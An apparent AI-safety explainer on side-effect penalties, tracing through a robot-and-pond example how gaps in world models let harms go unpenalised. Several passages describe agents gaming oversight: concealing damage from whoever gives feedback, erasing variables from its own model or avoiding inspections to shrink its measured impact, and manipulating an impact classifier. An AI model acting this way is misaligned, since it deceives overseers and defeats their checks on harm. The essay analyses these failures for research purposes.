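This result helps separate lacking a concept of something from lacking inputs that distinguish it. The robot has no concept of lava in either version. In the first, lava produces unusual raw numbers, so the abstraction map φ does not merge it with familiar terrain, while in the second, the classifier at least partly merges them before the robot reasons about rewards. The microbes are a more extreme example of the second case. Live and dead microbes give the robot identical inputs, so no reward function defined on those inputs can assign them different values.

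Worst-case planning also has a drawback, because the robot would avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The researchers expect that the designer will need to answer follow-up questions. They also warn that the method will fail if none of the reward functions the robot considers comes close to the true one. For instance, if a robot represented terrain by its red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of those values would be unlikely to express what the designer wanted.

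Later work relaxes some of these limits. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only that the robot can do Bayesian inference over the possible true rewards, which need not be weighted sums. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments and treats all of them as evidence, so a designer thinks about more situations. This could help with the pond if the designer knew that one of the environments contained microbes and the robot's inputs distinguished that environment from the others.

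### Pessimism about unprecedented events

Inverse reward design makes the robot cautious about rewards but takes its predictions of what will happen as given. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that is also cautious about its world model.

The agent considers a very large set of world models and updates their probabilities as it gains experience. At each step it lists the models from most to least probable, stopping when their total probability exceeds a chosen level β. It prefers the plan with the best worst case across the listed models.

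Suppose the robot gives 90% probability to a model in which both ways of emptying the bucket are safe, 7% to one in which pouring leads to a very low reward, and 3% to one in which storing does. With β at 0.8, only the first model is on the list, so the robot pours. With β at 0.95, the list also includes the second model, so the robot stores the solvent. With β at 0.98, all three models are on the list, and both actions have a very low worst-case reward.

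An agent this cautious might never try anything, so it has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose actions for it. To decide whether to ask, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities. If the mentor's result in that world would beat the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action for that step.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. They also prove a theorem about precedent. For any event in a broad class, the designer can choose β so that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent never causes that event unless the mentor has caused it first. The designer does not have to know how to describe the event.

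This could protect the microbes without anyone mentioning them. If the mentor always takes solvent to the store, even if only out of habit or because of a regulation she has never questioned, then pouring it down the drain is unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not do it. But if she doesn't know about the microbes and pours solvent down the drain once, there is a precedent and the theorem no longer rules out pouring. Cohen and Hutter raise a related concern that a mentor who only watches and intervenes may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster.

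The proofs assume that the true environment is among the models the agent considers. To make this a safe assumption, Cohen and Hutter suggest a very large set of models, roughly every world whose behaviour a computer program could generate. Some of those worlds have ponds with microbes, so the idealized agent does not leave the microbes out. Its calculations are intractable, but Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of its safety. A robot limited to models built from buckets and pond colours would not meet the assumption, and even the worst case it considers could miss the microbes, as its best guess does.

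### Two kinds of pond

Suppose half of all ponds contain microbes, pouring solvent into a pond always kills them, and the robot's model represents both kinds of pond identically. Someone tests the water after each visit and reports a penalty of 1 if microbes have died and 0 otherwise. This feedback is accurate, immediate and complete.

The robot still learns the same penalty for every pond. R_N depends only on the model state and the action, and these are the same at both kinds of pond when the robot pours solvent. Half the reports are 1 and half are 0, so a robot that predicts the average learns a penalty of 0.5. Saisubramanian and colleagues likewise propose using the expected penalty when one model state stands for several real states with different harms.

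With a weight μ, as in the earlier examples, pouring scores 9 − 0.5μ and storing scores 7. If μ is above 4, the robot stores the solvent at every pond, which loses 2 points without protecting anything at the half that have no microbes. If μ is below 4, it pours at every pond and kills the microbes wherever there are any. No value of μ makes it store only where there are microbes. Slack does not help either, because the robot always stores with a slack of 2 or more and always pours with less.

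More feedback would make the robot more certain that the penalty is 0.5. A different way of combining the reports would only move the threshold. If the robot used the worst report instead of the average, the penalty would be 1 everywhere, and it would store at every pond once μ exceeded 2.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this kind of gap by removing features from their agents' models. One model represented whether a robot was pushing a box but not what surface the robot was on, and another represented a car's speed but not whether there were puddles or pedestrians. The agents then received conflicting feedback about situations their models could not distinguish, and were worse at learning to avoid harm. For example, the car could learn that driving fast was sometimes harmful but not where it was harmful.

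In practice the feedback would be worse, because people report only the harms they notice. Suppose nobody tests the water and the owner complains only when her pond turns green, which happens in 30% of the cases where the microbes die. Even if every complaint reaches the robot and it connects each one with the right action, it receives a complaint after only 15% of its visits. The learned penalty is 0.15, so μ must exceed 13.3 before the robot stores the solvent. If the water never changed colour, the learned penalty would be zero.

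The robot could also learn to prevent complaints by adding the chemical that stops algae, which again gives a total of 8 at every μ. Once μ exceeds 6.67, this total is higher than the totals for storing and for pouring alone, so the robot learns to hide the damage from the person giving feedback, even though the feedback is honest.

### Adding the missing variable

Conflicting feedback can at least reveal that the model is missing something. If a harm always follows from the same conditions, then two different reports about the same action in the same model state mean that the model is treating different situations as one state, unless one of the reports is wrong. With accurate reports on the two kinds of pond, the chance that ten in a row would agree is about 0.2%. The robot would soon have evidence of a gap in its model, but that evidence would not identify what was missing.

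The new variable can represent the microbes or something correlated with them, such as reeds. Suppose half of all ponds have reeds, and microbes live in 90% of the ponds with reeds and 10% of those without.

| What the model can distinguish | Learned penalty for pouring | When the robot stores the solvent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 at every pond | At every pond if μ > 4 |
| Reeds | 0.9 with reeds, 0.1 without | At ponds with reeds if μ > 2.22, and at the others too if μ > 20 |
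| Microbes | 1 with microbes, 0 without | Only at ponds with microbes, if μ > 2 |

When the model has a variable for reeds and μ is 5, the robot pours only at ponds without reeds. It kills the microbes at 5% of all ponds and can use the faster method at half of them. This is why Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that harm correlates with features the agent already represents. Those features must carry some information about where the harm occurs, even if they don't include the harm itself.

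With a variable that identified the microbes exactly, the robot would score 7 at half the ponds and 9 at the rest, for an average of 8 per pond. Without the variable, it averages 7 if μ exceeds 4. A sensor is therefore worth up to 1 point per pond. But this value becomes apparent only after someone has thought to look for microbes and has reported their deaths.

Someone also has to choose which variable to add. In the Boston case, developers could see the gulls in front of the cars and knew how birds react, so they knew what information to add. The microbe case is harder, because a robot with conflicting reports could consider reeds, depth, shade, the date or many other properties. Its old reports may not help it choose, since it would not have recorded whether each pond had reeds.

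People can sometimes avoid this problem by changing the environment instead of the model. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this with a robot that could damage a rug or a vase while pushing a box. A simulated designer could choose from 24 modifications, such as covering the rug or moving the vase to a corner. After observing at most five of the robot's trips, the designer found a modification that prevented the damage. Feedback failed in the same test, partly because the robot's model lacked the relevant features and partly because the researchers had allowed the robot no slack for a longer route.

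The owner could lock the drain at every pond that contains microbes. The robot would then store the solvent at those ponds and pour it at the others, for any value of μ and without a new variable for microbes. But the owner would first have to know which ponds contain them.

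## Would a more detailed model solve the problem?

One extra variable is enough for the pond. Once the model represents the microbes and predicts that solvent will kill them, the robot stores the solvent whenever μ is above 1.54. But someone has to think of including the microbes. A designer who doesn't know which variable is missing might try to add all of them by describing the world molecule by molecule. Killing a microbe, like any other physical harm, rearranges molecules, so no cell of such a model would contain both a harmed pond and an unharmed one.

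Such a model would be far too large to run, and even with fast enough computers it would not solve the problem. Yudkowsky objects that, at fine enough detail, every action affects everything. Twitching a thumb, for example, changes very slightly the forces on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. If the penalty counts affected variables, it is close to its maximum for every action, so it has no influence on which action the agent chooses.

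### A million molecules

Suppose the robot's model is correct about the microbes and the pond's colour, and the designer adds a million variables for the positions of molecules in and around the pond. Anything the robot does disturbs the air and the ground, so assume that pouring and storing each change half the molecular variables relative to doing nothing. Let R be the expected fraction of the 1,000,002 variables that change, with the bucket exempt as before.

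| Action | Expected number of variables changed | R | Total u − μR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour down the drain | 500,001.3 | 0.5000003 | 9 − 0.5000003μ |
| Carry to the store | 500,000 | 0.4999990 | 7 − 0.4999990μ |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalties for pouring and storing differ by only 0.0000013. The robot prefers storing to pouring only if the penalty weight μ is above about 1.54 million, and it prefers storing to doing nothing only if μ is below 14, so no weight makes it store. It pours if μ is below 18 and does nothing if μ is above 18.

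If R is the number of changed variables instead of the fraction, the thresholds are 1.54 and 0.000014, which are also incompatible. With R as a count, ten molecular variables, rather than a million, are enough to leave no value of μ that works. With nine, the robot stores the solvent if μ is between 1.54 and 1.56.

The result changes if the baseline is a world where nobody switched the robot on. An idle robot also disturbs molecules, because its circuits move electrons and warm the air. If idling changed half of the molecular variables too, the penalty for them would cancel, and the robot would store the solvent once μ exceeded 1.54 million. But this requires all the actions to disturb almost exactly the same number of molecules, and carrying a bucket to the store takes longer than emptying it down a drain. If storing changed just two more molecular variables than pouring, pouring would get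 the lower penalty even though it kills the microbes.

Measures that compare probabilities can miss even the small difference in the table. If the model predicted every molecule exactly, neither action's forecast would share any outcome with the baseline, so total variation would be 1, its maximum, for both. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, would be infinite in their setting, because one forecast gives probability 1 to the AI being on and the other gives probability 1 to it being off. They suggest looking for a bounded measure and leave open whether one would work, but a bounded measure can still reach its maximum for every plan.

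They add that a safe range of μ can disappear even without molecular detail, if the AI can predict that news of it doing anything at all will affect economic policy, philosophy or the later development of AI.

### Weights and distances

The designer could keep the molecular variables but give each one a millionth of the weight of the colour or the microbes. If R is the weighted sum of changes, it is 0.5 for storing and 1.8 for pouring. The robot then stores the solvent whenever μ is between 1.54 and 14.

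This works because the model in the example has a separate variable for the microbes. In a purely molecular model, "the microbes are alive" would instead be a pattern across many thousands of variables, and the designer could give it a large weight only after describing the pattern. So the most detailed model can distinguish a live pond from a dead one without solving the original problem, which was that she hadn't thought of microbes. If she gave every molecular variable a small weight, the difference would again barely change the penalty, much as with Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse variables. Choosing the right weights may also require human values.

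Another option is to measure how far things move instead of counting how many change. Yudkowsky considers adding up how far every atom is expected to end up from where it would have been if the AI had done nothing. An infinitesimal push on a distant atom then adds almost nothing to the penalty, so twitching a thumb no longer counts as a large effect on the galaxy.

However, the distance that matter moves is a poor measure of harm. Suppose the bucket holds 10 kilograms of solvent, the store is 100 metres away, and the drain carries the solvent 20 metres to the pond. If impact is mass times distance, storing the solvent has five times the impact of pouring it. The microbes weigh a few grams and can die without moving, so their deaths add little or nothing to the measured impact. The designer could exempt the solvent, since moving it is the task, but the robot would still have to move its own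 much heavier body to the store and back.

### Chaotic systems and foreseeable effects

Measuring distance also fails when small differences grow. In a *chaotic* system such as the weather, nearly identical starting states lead to very different later ones. When the robot carries a bucket, it slightly disturbs the air. If that difference doubled every two days, it would grow about a billionfold in 60 days. The weather would eventually differ from the baseline as much as one year's weather differs from another's.

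Yudkowsky thinks this could make an agent permissive. If every action it could take would change the weather as much as possible, it incurs no extra penalty for sending a hurricane to a particular place or destroying a target with lightning. It might also set up a weather-control system so that its later actions would not disturb the weather any further.

On the podcast AXRP in 2021, host Daniel Filan asked Victoria Krakovna about the butterfly case. He thought the changed weather probably shouldn't count as a side effect, then asked about someone who changed it deliberately. Filan also included a case called Chaotic Hurricanes in *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods*, a collection of situations for checking side-effect penalties. He warns there that he has probably misjudged the right answer to at least one case or included at least one that makes no sense.

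One proposal is to count only foreseeable effects. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice, partly because he gets apricots instead of biscuits, and she wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to call this a high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such an election. They therefore ask which changes someone could have predicted from knowing that the AI was on. Naiff and Goel want a measure of predictable impact for a similar reason: lifting a finger now could affect the weather, which could delay a conception by a few seconds and lead to the birth of a different person.

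The penalty compares probabilities instead of outcomes. Suppose a city has a 5% chance of a hurricane this season. Storing the solvent may determine whether one arrives, but the robot cannot tell whether it makes a hurricane more or less likely, so its forecast stays at 5% and the penalty is zero. An agent that could steer storms might raise the probability to 90%, a change of 85 percentage points.

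The proposal therefore handles Filan's deliberate case, because an agent must predict where a hurricane will go in order to aim it. Steering storms with small disturbances may be possible. In experiments with a deep-learning weather model, small nudges applied days in advance shifted a simulated hurricane's track away from a major city. The penalty would miss such a plan if it used a cruder weather model than the agent used for planning.

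Comparing probabilities also keeps the million molecular variables from adding to R if the robot can't predict them, because each variable then has the same probabilities under every action. If R is the sum of the changes in probability, storing scores 7 at every μ and beats pouring when μ exceeds 1.54. Armstrong and Levinstein regard the AI's limited foresight as an advantage because it helps separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

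But suppose a more capable robot could predict five definite molecular changes that both pouring and storing would cause. Storing would then need μ above 1.54 to beat pouring and below 1.4 to beat doing nothing, so no value of μ would make the robot choose storing. This remedy for a very detailed model therefore depends on the agent being unable to use most of the detail.

Yudkowsky worries that the proposal confuses the agent's knowledge with the world. He asks whether it would be acceptable to release poison into the environment as long as you didn't know who would get hurt.

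Whether a more detailed model would solve the problem depends partly on how the penalty compares the forecasts. Suppose each of a city's ten million residents has an independent 1% chance of dying this year, and a poison will kill one extra person on average.

| How the penalty compares the forecasts | R for releasing the poison |
|---|---|
| Largest change in any one resident's chance of dying | 0.0000001 |
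| Total variation distance for the number of deaths | About 0.0013 |
| Change in the expected number of deaths | 1 |

The third measure counts the death in full, even though nobody can identify the victim. The second gives almost no weight to the death because the yearly total typically varies by about 300 anyway. So if the designer chooses the measure carefully, the penalty can count a death even when the victim is unknown.

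But R is zero on all three measures if the agent doesn't know that the substance is poisonous. Yudkowsky's worry seems right here, and the robot is in the same position when its model doesn't include microbes. If the penalty is limited to foreseeable effects, the agent isn't penalized for effects it fails to foresee, including those it could easily have found out about.

### A model that changes during use

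A learning agent may acquire the extra detail after its designers have finished testing it. Yudkowsky describes an agent whose early causal model is small, so most of its actions seem to leave most of the world untouched. The penalty works as intended and the agent is safe. The agent later learns a finer model, in which every action affects everything light from it could reach. The penalty is now about the same for every action and no longer restrains the agent. He warns that this could happen after the AI has become too intelligent for people to shut down.

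The pond is a small example of this. Let R be the fraction of variables changed and μ be 5. At first the model includes only the colour and the microbes, and then the robot learns about the million molecules.

| The robot's model | Total for storing | Total for pouring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and microbes | 7 | 9 − 5 × 0.65 = 5.75 | Store |
| Colour, microbes and a million molecules | 7 − 2.5 = 4.5 | 9 − 2.5 = 6.5 | Pour |

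The robot pours because it has learned more, even though it still knows about the microbes and the task and penalty weight are the same. If R were the number of changed variables instead of the fraction, the same discovery would make the robot do nothing. Dividing by the number of variables therefore determines whether the robot becomes useless or harmful here.

Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when concepts that work in one model break down in another. His slides, *“Generalised” Models*, give examples from physics, such as the move from the ideal gas laws to van der Waals' laws, then to bouncing atoms and quantum models. Under the ideal gas laws, a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure are in the same state. Under van der Waals' laws, they are in different states, partly because their molecules differ in size. A rule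 written for the one old state may not determine how to treat each of the new ones.

When a model becomes more detailed, it is often obvious how to carry over the old penalty, but not always. Suppose a penalty applies to green water, and every green pond the robot has seen was full of algae. A more detailed model then separates the colour of the surface from the amount of algae. A penalty on either would match the old one in every familiar pond, but the two would differ for a pond that someone had dyed green and for a pond with algae growing under a clear surface. The old penalty doesn't determine which is correct, because its designer never had to choose between them. Armstrong suggests that the AI treat such differences as a signal to become more cautious or ask people for guidance.

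People's judgements of impact can also change when their beliefs change. Naiff and Goel give the example of private blasphemy, which a believer may consider very serious but may think has little impact after losing their faith. Naiff and Goel want an agent's measure of impact to keep matching human judgement as the agent learns. If the old measure stops working, they want its replacement to track what people care about.

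### Carrying a penalty into a new model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, offers a procedure for a closely related problem, keeping a goal when the agent replaces its ontology. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. If the goal refers to the movement of atoms and the agent adopts a quantum ontology that may not contain atoms, it can no longer evaluate a state. A penalty on the movement of atoms would have a similar fault. Yudkowsky notes that it would drop to zero once the AI decided there were only quarks.

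De Blanc proposes building a map φ from the new ontology to the old one. The agent scores a new state by translating it with φ and applying its old utility function U. φ resembles the abstraction map used so far, but it connects two models instead of connecting the world to a model. It can also map one new state to several old ones with different probabilities.

The procedure applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next state, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of each observation. The old model has the subscript 0 and the new one the subscript 1. The procedure also needs a map ψ from old states to new ones, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ even though it may not be a true inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other:

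1. Translate a state of the new model into the old model with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action will do.
3. Translate the prediction back with ψ and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same in the opposite direction, and check that the models also agree about what the agent will observe.

A computer then searches for the maps with the smallest total mismatch:

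Σₓ KL(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ KL(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. The printed formula has an extra map in both observation terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, so the version here follows de Blanc's description in words.

He tested the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The search found several imperfect solutions. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about equally between the old second and third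 squares. The result was sensible, with the right end keeping a utility of 1 and every other square getting 0.

De Blanc says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is a fair description of the old corridor, where the inner squares return to themselves about 85% of the time, but in the new corridor the middle square does so only 28% of the time.

De Blanc doesn't discuss side-effect penalties, but his method could carry one in principle. An attainable utility penalty is the easiest case, because its auxiliary goals are already utility functions and φ can translate each of them. For a penalty that compares forecasts, the agent could translate both forecasts before comparing them:

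R(plan) = D(φF(plan), φF(baseline))

F is now the new model's forecast. If the search finds a map that ignores the molecules, that map keeps the penalty from saturating. The robot that stored the solvent at μ = 5 would still store it after learning about the million molecules.

But the translated penalty would not protect anything the old model left out. Suppose the old model represented only the pond's colour and the new one also represents its microbes. The search for φ uses only how states behave and what the agent observes, so φ will presumably translate clear water as "clear" whether the microbes are alive or dead. If their death leaves no trace, the translated penalty is zero, even though the robot now predicts their death.

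The robot would benefit from better predictions about the *old* variables, such as a new rule that pouring can turn the pond green. But the penalty would count only the colour, so μ would have to be larger than if it also counted the microbes. The designer could add new variables to the translated penalty, but adding all of them would bring back saturation, and she can't choose among them without deciding which matter.

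The map can also distort the penalty in smaller ways. In the old corridor, the total variation distance between any two squares is 1. After translation, the distance between the new middle square and either neighbour is about 0.5, because φ splits the middle square in two. A penalty on movement would therefore be about half as large for these steps as for a step away from either end.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. A model with a million molecular variables is far larger than his corridor example. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. He mentions that an agent could avoid the problem if its goals referred only to its observations, which don't change with its ontology. But he finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the environment, and an agent might manipulate a signal that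 only represents the environment.

### An agent that alters its own model

An agent's world model can change because the agent learns something, but the agent might also alter it to make its impact look small. Naiff and Goel compare this with reward tampering, where an agent interferes with whatever calculates its reward. They think the incentive to alter a world model is even stronger, because changing the model also helps an agent achieve goals in the real world.

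However, an agent that falsifies its model will usually make worse plans. Its incentive to do so is therefore strongest where the error doesn't affect the task, as with the microbes, or where it can plan with one model and calculate the penalty with another.

Suppose μ is 5, R counts expected changes, and the robot accurately models the colour and the microbes. Storing scores 7, and pouring scores 9 − 6.5 = 2.5. With half a point of effort, the robot could erase from its model the microbes and the rule that links the drain to the pond's colour, and it would then pour the solvent.

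Whether the robot gains by doing this depends on when it calculates the penalty. If it evaluates the whole plan with its present model, it foresees the dead microbes and a possible green pond, so the plan scores 8.5 − 6.5 = 2 and the robot stores the solvent. If it calculates the penalty only when it pours, using the model it has then, R will be zero, so the plan scores 8.5 and the robot erases the variable.

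Armstrong and Levinstein consider a version of the first case. An AI committed to low impact should want its future copies to have low impact too, so changes to its probability estimates might not matter. They don't find this fully reassuring, and think the designer should define the probability estimates in R abstractly rather than as "the output of that box over there", because the AI could physically modify the box. A sloppy definition might also let the AI change R by changing how it processes information before that information reaches the box.

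With a penalty of the second kind, the robot could also score higher by not learning. A robot whose model has no microbes and no rule about the drain pours the solvent and scores 9. If it inspected the pond with a microscope and added the microbes to its model, it would store the solvent and score 7. It could learn from other ponds that inspections tend to lower its score, which would give it a reason to avoid them.

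Naiff and Goel suggest keeping the measure of impact separate from the agent's learning. Once the agent had a world model, people would rate the impact of its actions, and developers would use the ratings to train an impact classifier without changing that model. This training could not itself cause splintering, though Naiff and Goel expect that the agent might learn to manipulate the classifier. Developers would also have to decide whether to let the world model change when the agent learns something new. If it changes, the classifier may no longer fit it. If it stays fixed and has no variable for the microbes, the robot cannot learn about them from the ratings.

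## What learned world models leave out, and what experiments show

The robot's designers chose the two variables in its model. Many current agents instead learn their world models from data, and the information such a model keeps depends on what it is trained to predict. A side-effect penalty can detect a harm through coarse variables or lost abilities only if the model predicts the harm's effects on them.

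Recent definitions of a world model allow it to leave things out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) doesn't require a model to capture every aspect of the environment. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) aims for a simulator that is faithful enough about whatever matters for the agent's decisions. *Physical AI* (2026) judges a model by the questions people intend to use it to answer. A logo, for example, may not matter for predicting whether a cup will spill, but it can be essential for identifying a reagent. To calculate a side-effect penalty, the agent needs to know what else an action changes, and a model built only for the task may not represent those changes.

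### How training merges states

Research on state abstraction asks which states an agent can treat as one without losing what it needs to solve its problem. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought the earlier definitions into one framework. One of the strictest is *bisimulation*, which merges two states only if they give the same rewards and lead to the same cells with the same probabilities. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), a survey, also calls it model-irrelevance abstraction. Two states s₁ and s₂ can share a cell if, for every action a and every cell c:

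R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ_{s′ in c} P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ_{s′ in c} P(s′ | s₂, a)

Here R is the reward, not the penalty.

In the pond example, the bucket is full or empty, the water is clear or green, and the microbes are alive or dead, which makes eight combinations. The task reward and the bucket's next state depend only on the bucket's current state and the robot's action. Bisimulation therefore needs just two cells, "full" and "empty". It drops the microbes and the pond's colour, which was the only side effect the penalty could still measure. The robot can still plan its task perfectly with this model, but the penalty is zero for every action.

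The result changes if the model has to predict more. Suppose that if the water turns green, it does so within a month of the microbes' death.

| What the model has to predict | Does it need the colour? | Does it need the microbes? |
|---|---|---|
| The task reward | No | No |
| The task reward and a bonus for clear water | Yes | Yes, while their death could still turn the water green |
| Everything the robot will see | Yes | Yes, while their death could still turn the water green |
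| Everything the robot will see, including weekly microscope tests | Yes | Yes |

In the second and third rows, a clear pond with dead microbes may turn green next week and a clear pond with live ones won't, so the model cannot treat them as the same state. An internal variable meaning "this pond may turn green" is enough to distinguish them without any concept of a microbe, and the robot can set it from its memory of having poured the solvent. If the penalty counts changes to that variable as well as to the colour, R for pouring is 1.3, the same as with a variable for the microbes.

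But the model can discard this variable after a month if the water is still clear, because the dead microbes then no longer affect anything it has to predict. A penalty calculated from the state at that point is only 0.3, the same as for a model that includes just the colour. A learned model therefore needs to represent a harm only while that harm could affect its training targets.

Other definitions in Li and colleagues' framework merge more states. One merges states if each action has the same long-run value in all of them under the best policy. Another merges states that share a best action, even if the action's value differs. The second definition could treat two ponds as one state if pouring was the best action at both, even if it earned 9 points at one and 5 at the other.

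An omission can also carry over to later tasks. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* studies agents that reuse abstractions from earlier tasks, and measures the benefit by how quickly they find the best policy for a new task. A robot that reused its two-cell abstraction would learn quickly about other buckets, but its model would still leave out the pond.

### Models that predict only value

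Many agents choose actions by estimating the *value* of each state, the total discounted reward they can expect from it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose training a model only for this purpose. For a policy π and a function v that scores states, the model has to calculate the *Bellman update* correctly:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

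The update is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted score of the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of scoring functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

After the robot empties the bucket, it can earn no more reward, so the task value of the next state is zero whatever has happened to the pond. A model in which pouring kills the microbes and a model in which pouring is harmless therefore both give an update of 9, and training for task value does not favor the true one. If training produces the false model, a penalty on dead microbes is zero even though the model has a variable for the microbes.

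Adding scoring functions narrows the choice of models. A function that scores clear water 1 and green water 0 forces the model to predict clear water with probability 0.7 after pouring. The model could still predict that the microbes survive, and correcting this requires another function that scores live microbes. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models shrinks as the policies and functions become more varied, until only the true model remains.

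This suggests training the model to predict value for the auxiliary goals in an attainable utility penalty as well as for the task, so that it has to keep information about whatever affects those goals. But in Grimm and colleagues' result for finite worlds, guaranteeing a complete model takes as many independent functions as there are states, which is over a million for a world with only 20 yes-or-no variables. Like random goals, these functions also can't refer to microbes if the state description leaves them out.

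Developers have practical reasons to accept these omissions. A model that tries to predict every transition can use up its limited capacity on details that don't help with planning. Grimm and colleagues show that the best statistical fit to all transitions can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. They argue that value equivalence explains the success of systems such as MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), describes the ability of value-equivalent models to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task as an advantage.

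### Small objects in reconstructed images

Another common method trains a model to reconstruct or predict its observations, such as camera images. This training doesn't favor details that matter to the task, so it looks safer for a side-effect penalty. For example, a rug that covers half the floor takes up many pixels, so the model has to represent it even if the robot's reward never depends on rugs.

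This method can miss small objects. If training averages the error over all pixels, an object counts in proportion to the area it covers. An object of 2 × 2 pixels covers about 0.1% of a 64 × 64 image, so a model with limited capacity can omit it and still get 99.9% of the image right.

The two kinds of training therefore tend to omit different things. A model trained for task value may ignore a burning forest if the smoke never affects the task, but represent a small warning light that does. A model trained on images will probably represent the forest and may miss the light. The argument from coarse variables is therefore more plausible for models that predict observations, since large harms usually change much of what an agent sees. It is less plausible for models trained only for the task, which may not represent even a very large harm.

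### What capable agents have to represent

These omissions may disappear as agents become more general. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result in *General agents contain world models* that partly supports this. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of steps such as "reach this state, then that one". If the agent's success rate is close enough to the best possible, an observer can use its choices to reconstruct the probabilities that govern its environment.

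The method gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can empty its bucket into a pond a hundred times, and someone restores the pond after each attempt. The robot can aim for the pond to turn green at most k times or more than k times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. It aims for more than k when k is low and switches to at most k when k is high. If it switches near k = 30, an observer can infer from its behaviour that pouring turns the pond green about 30% of the time.

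Let n be the largest number of steps in a goal and δ the agent's greatest shortfall from the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate. The error in the reconstructed probability is at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the model's estimate for a transition with a true probability of 0.3 is off by at most 0.07, so the agent cannot have ignored that transition. If the true probability is 0.01, the error can be up to 0.015, so the model could put the chance at zero. Guaranteeing an error below 0.001 in that case would take goals of about 22,000 steps. Richens and colleagues also conclude that an agent with imperfect success or limited goals need not learn rare transitions, and they prove that an agent with only immediate goals need not have a world model.

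The method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The reconstructed model still had a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem supports Turner's view that an agent able to take over resources would have to represent what the resources let it do. It gives less reason to think an agent would represent the microbes. The proof can recover the probability that pouring kills them only from an agent that is competent at goals about dead and live microbes, and an agent can be excellent with buckets and colours without meeting that condition.

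The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, since the method repeats the same transition many times. This assumption fails if a population of microbes dies out and nobody can replace it. The proof therefore doesn't cover irreversible harms, which are among the main harms that side-effect penalties are meant to prevent. Capable agents probably still learn about many irreversible events, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

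Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes that assumption and allows agents that choose at random. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals in the proof refer to the true states. An agent that reliably achieves those goals must have the right probabilities, even if it never finds out whether it has succeeded.

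Cifuentes points out that the conclusion fails if the goals refer to observations instead of the underlying state. An agent that cannot see the underlying state can then be optimal without knowing anything about it. A robot with no microscope might therefore learn what solvent does to microbes if someone with a microscope scored its attempts to keep them alive. If every goal concerned the colour of the water, the robot would only need to learn about effects on the colour.

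Even an agent that has this knowledge may not use it to calculate the penalty. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows a model is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it. They suggest extracting such models to make agents safer, and a designer could in principle calculate the penalty from the extracted model. However, their test environment was far smaller than a real pond.

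### Agents that choose what to represent

More recent work lets the agent decide which concepts to keep. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) gave 70 people a causal puzzle about flasks that differed in temperature, colour and weight. At every step, participants chose whether to observe at a coarse, medium or fine level. Fine readings distinguished more values but were noisier.

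Participants chose the medium level of detail 43% of the time, the fine level 38% and the coarse level 19%, and they moved towards medium over the four tasks. Those who used the medium level more achieved somewhat more goals (a correlation of 0.24), while those who used the fine level more achieved fewer (−0.29). These modest correlations don't show that the choice of level caused the difference, but they suggest that omitting detail can help someone pursue a goal as well as save effort.

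The same researchers built an agent in which a language model proposes new concepts and rules for planning. A component called the Curator tests each proposal σ by its effect on sample goals g:

score(σ) = q(σ) × Σ_g [p(g | M with σ) − p(g | M)] − λc(σ)

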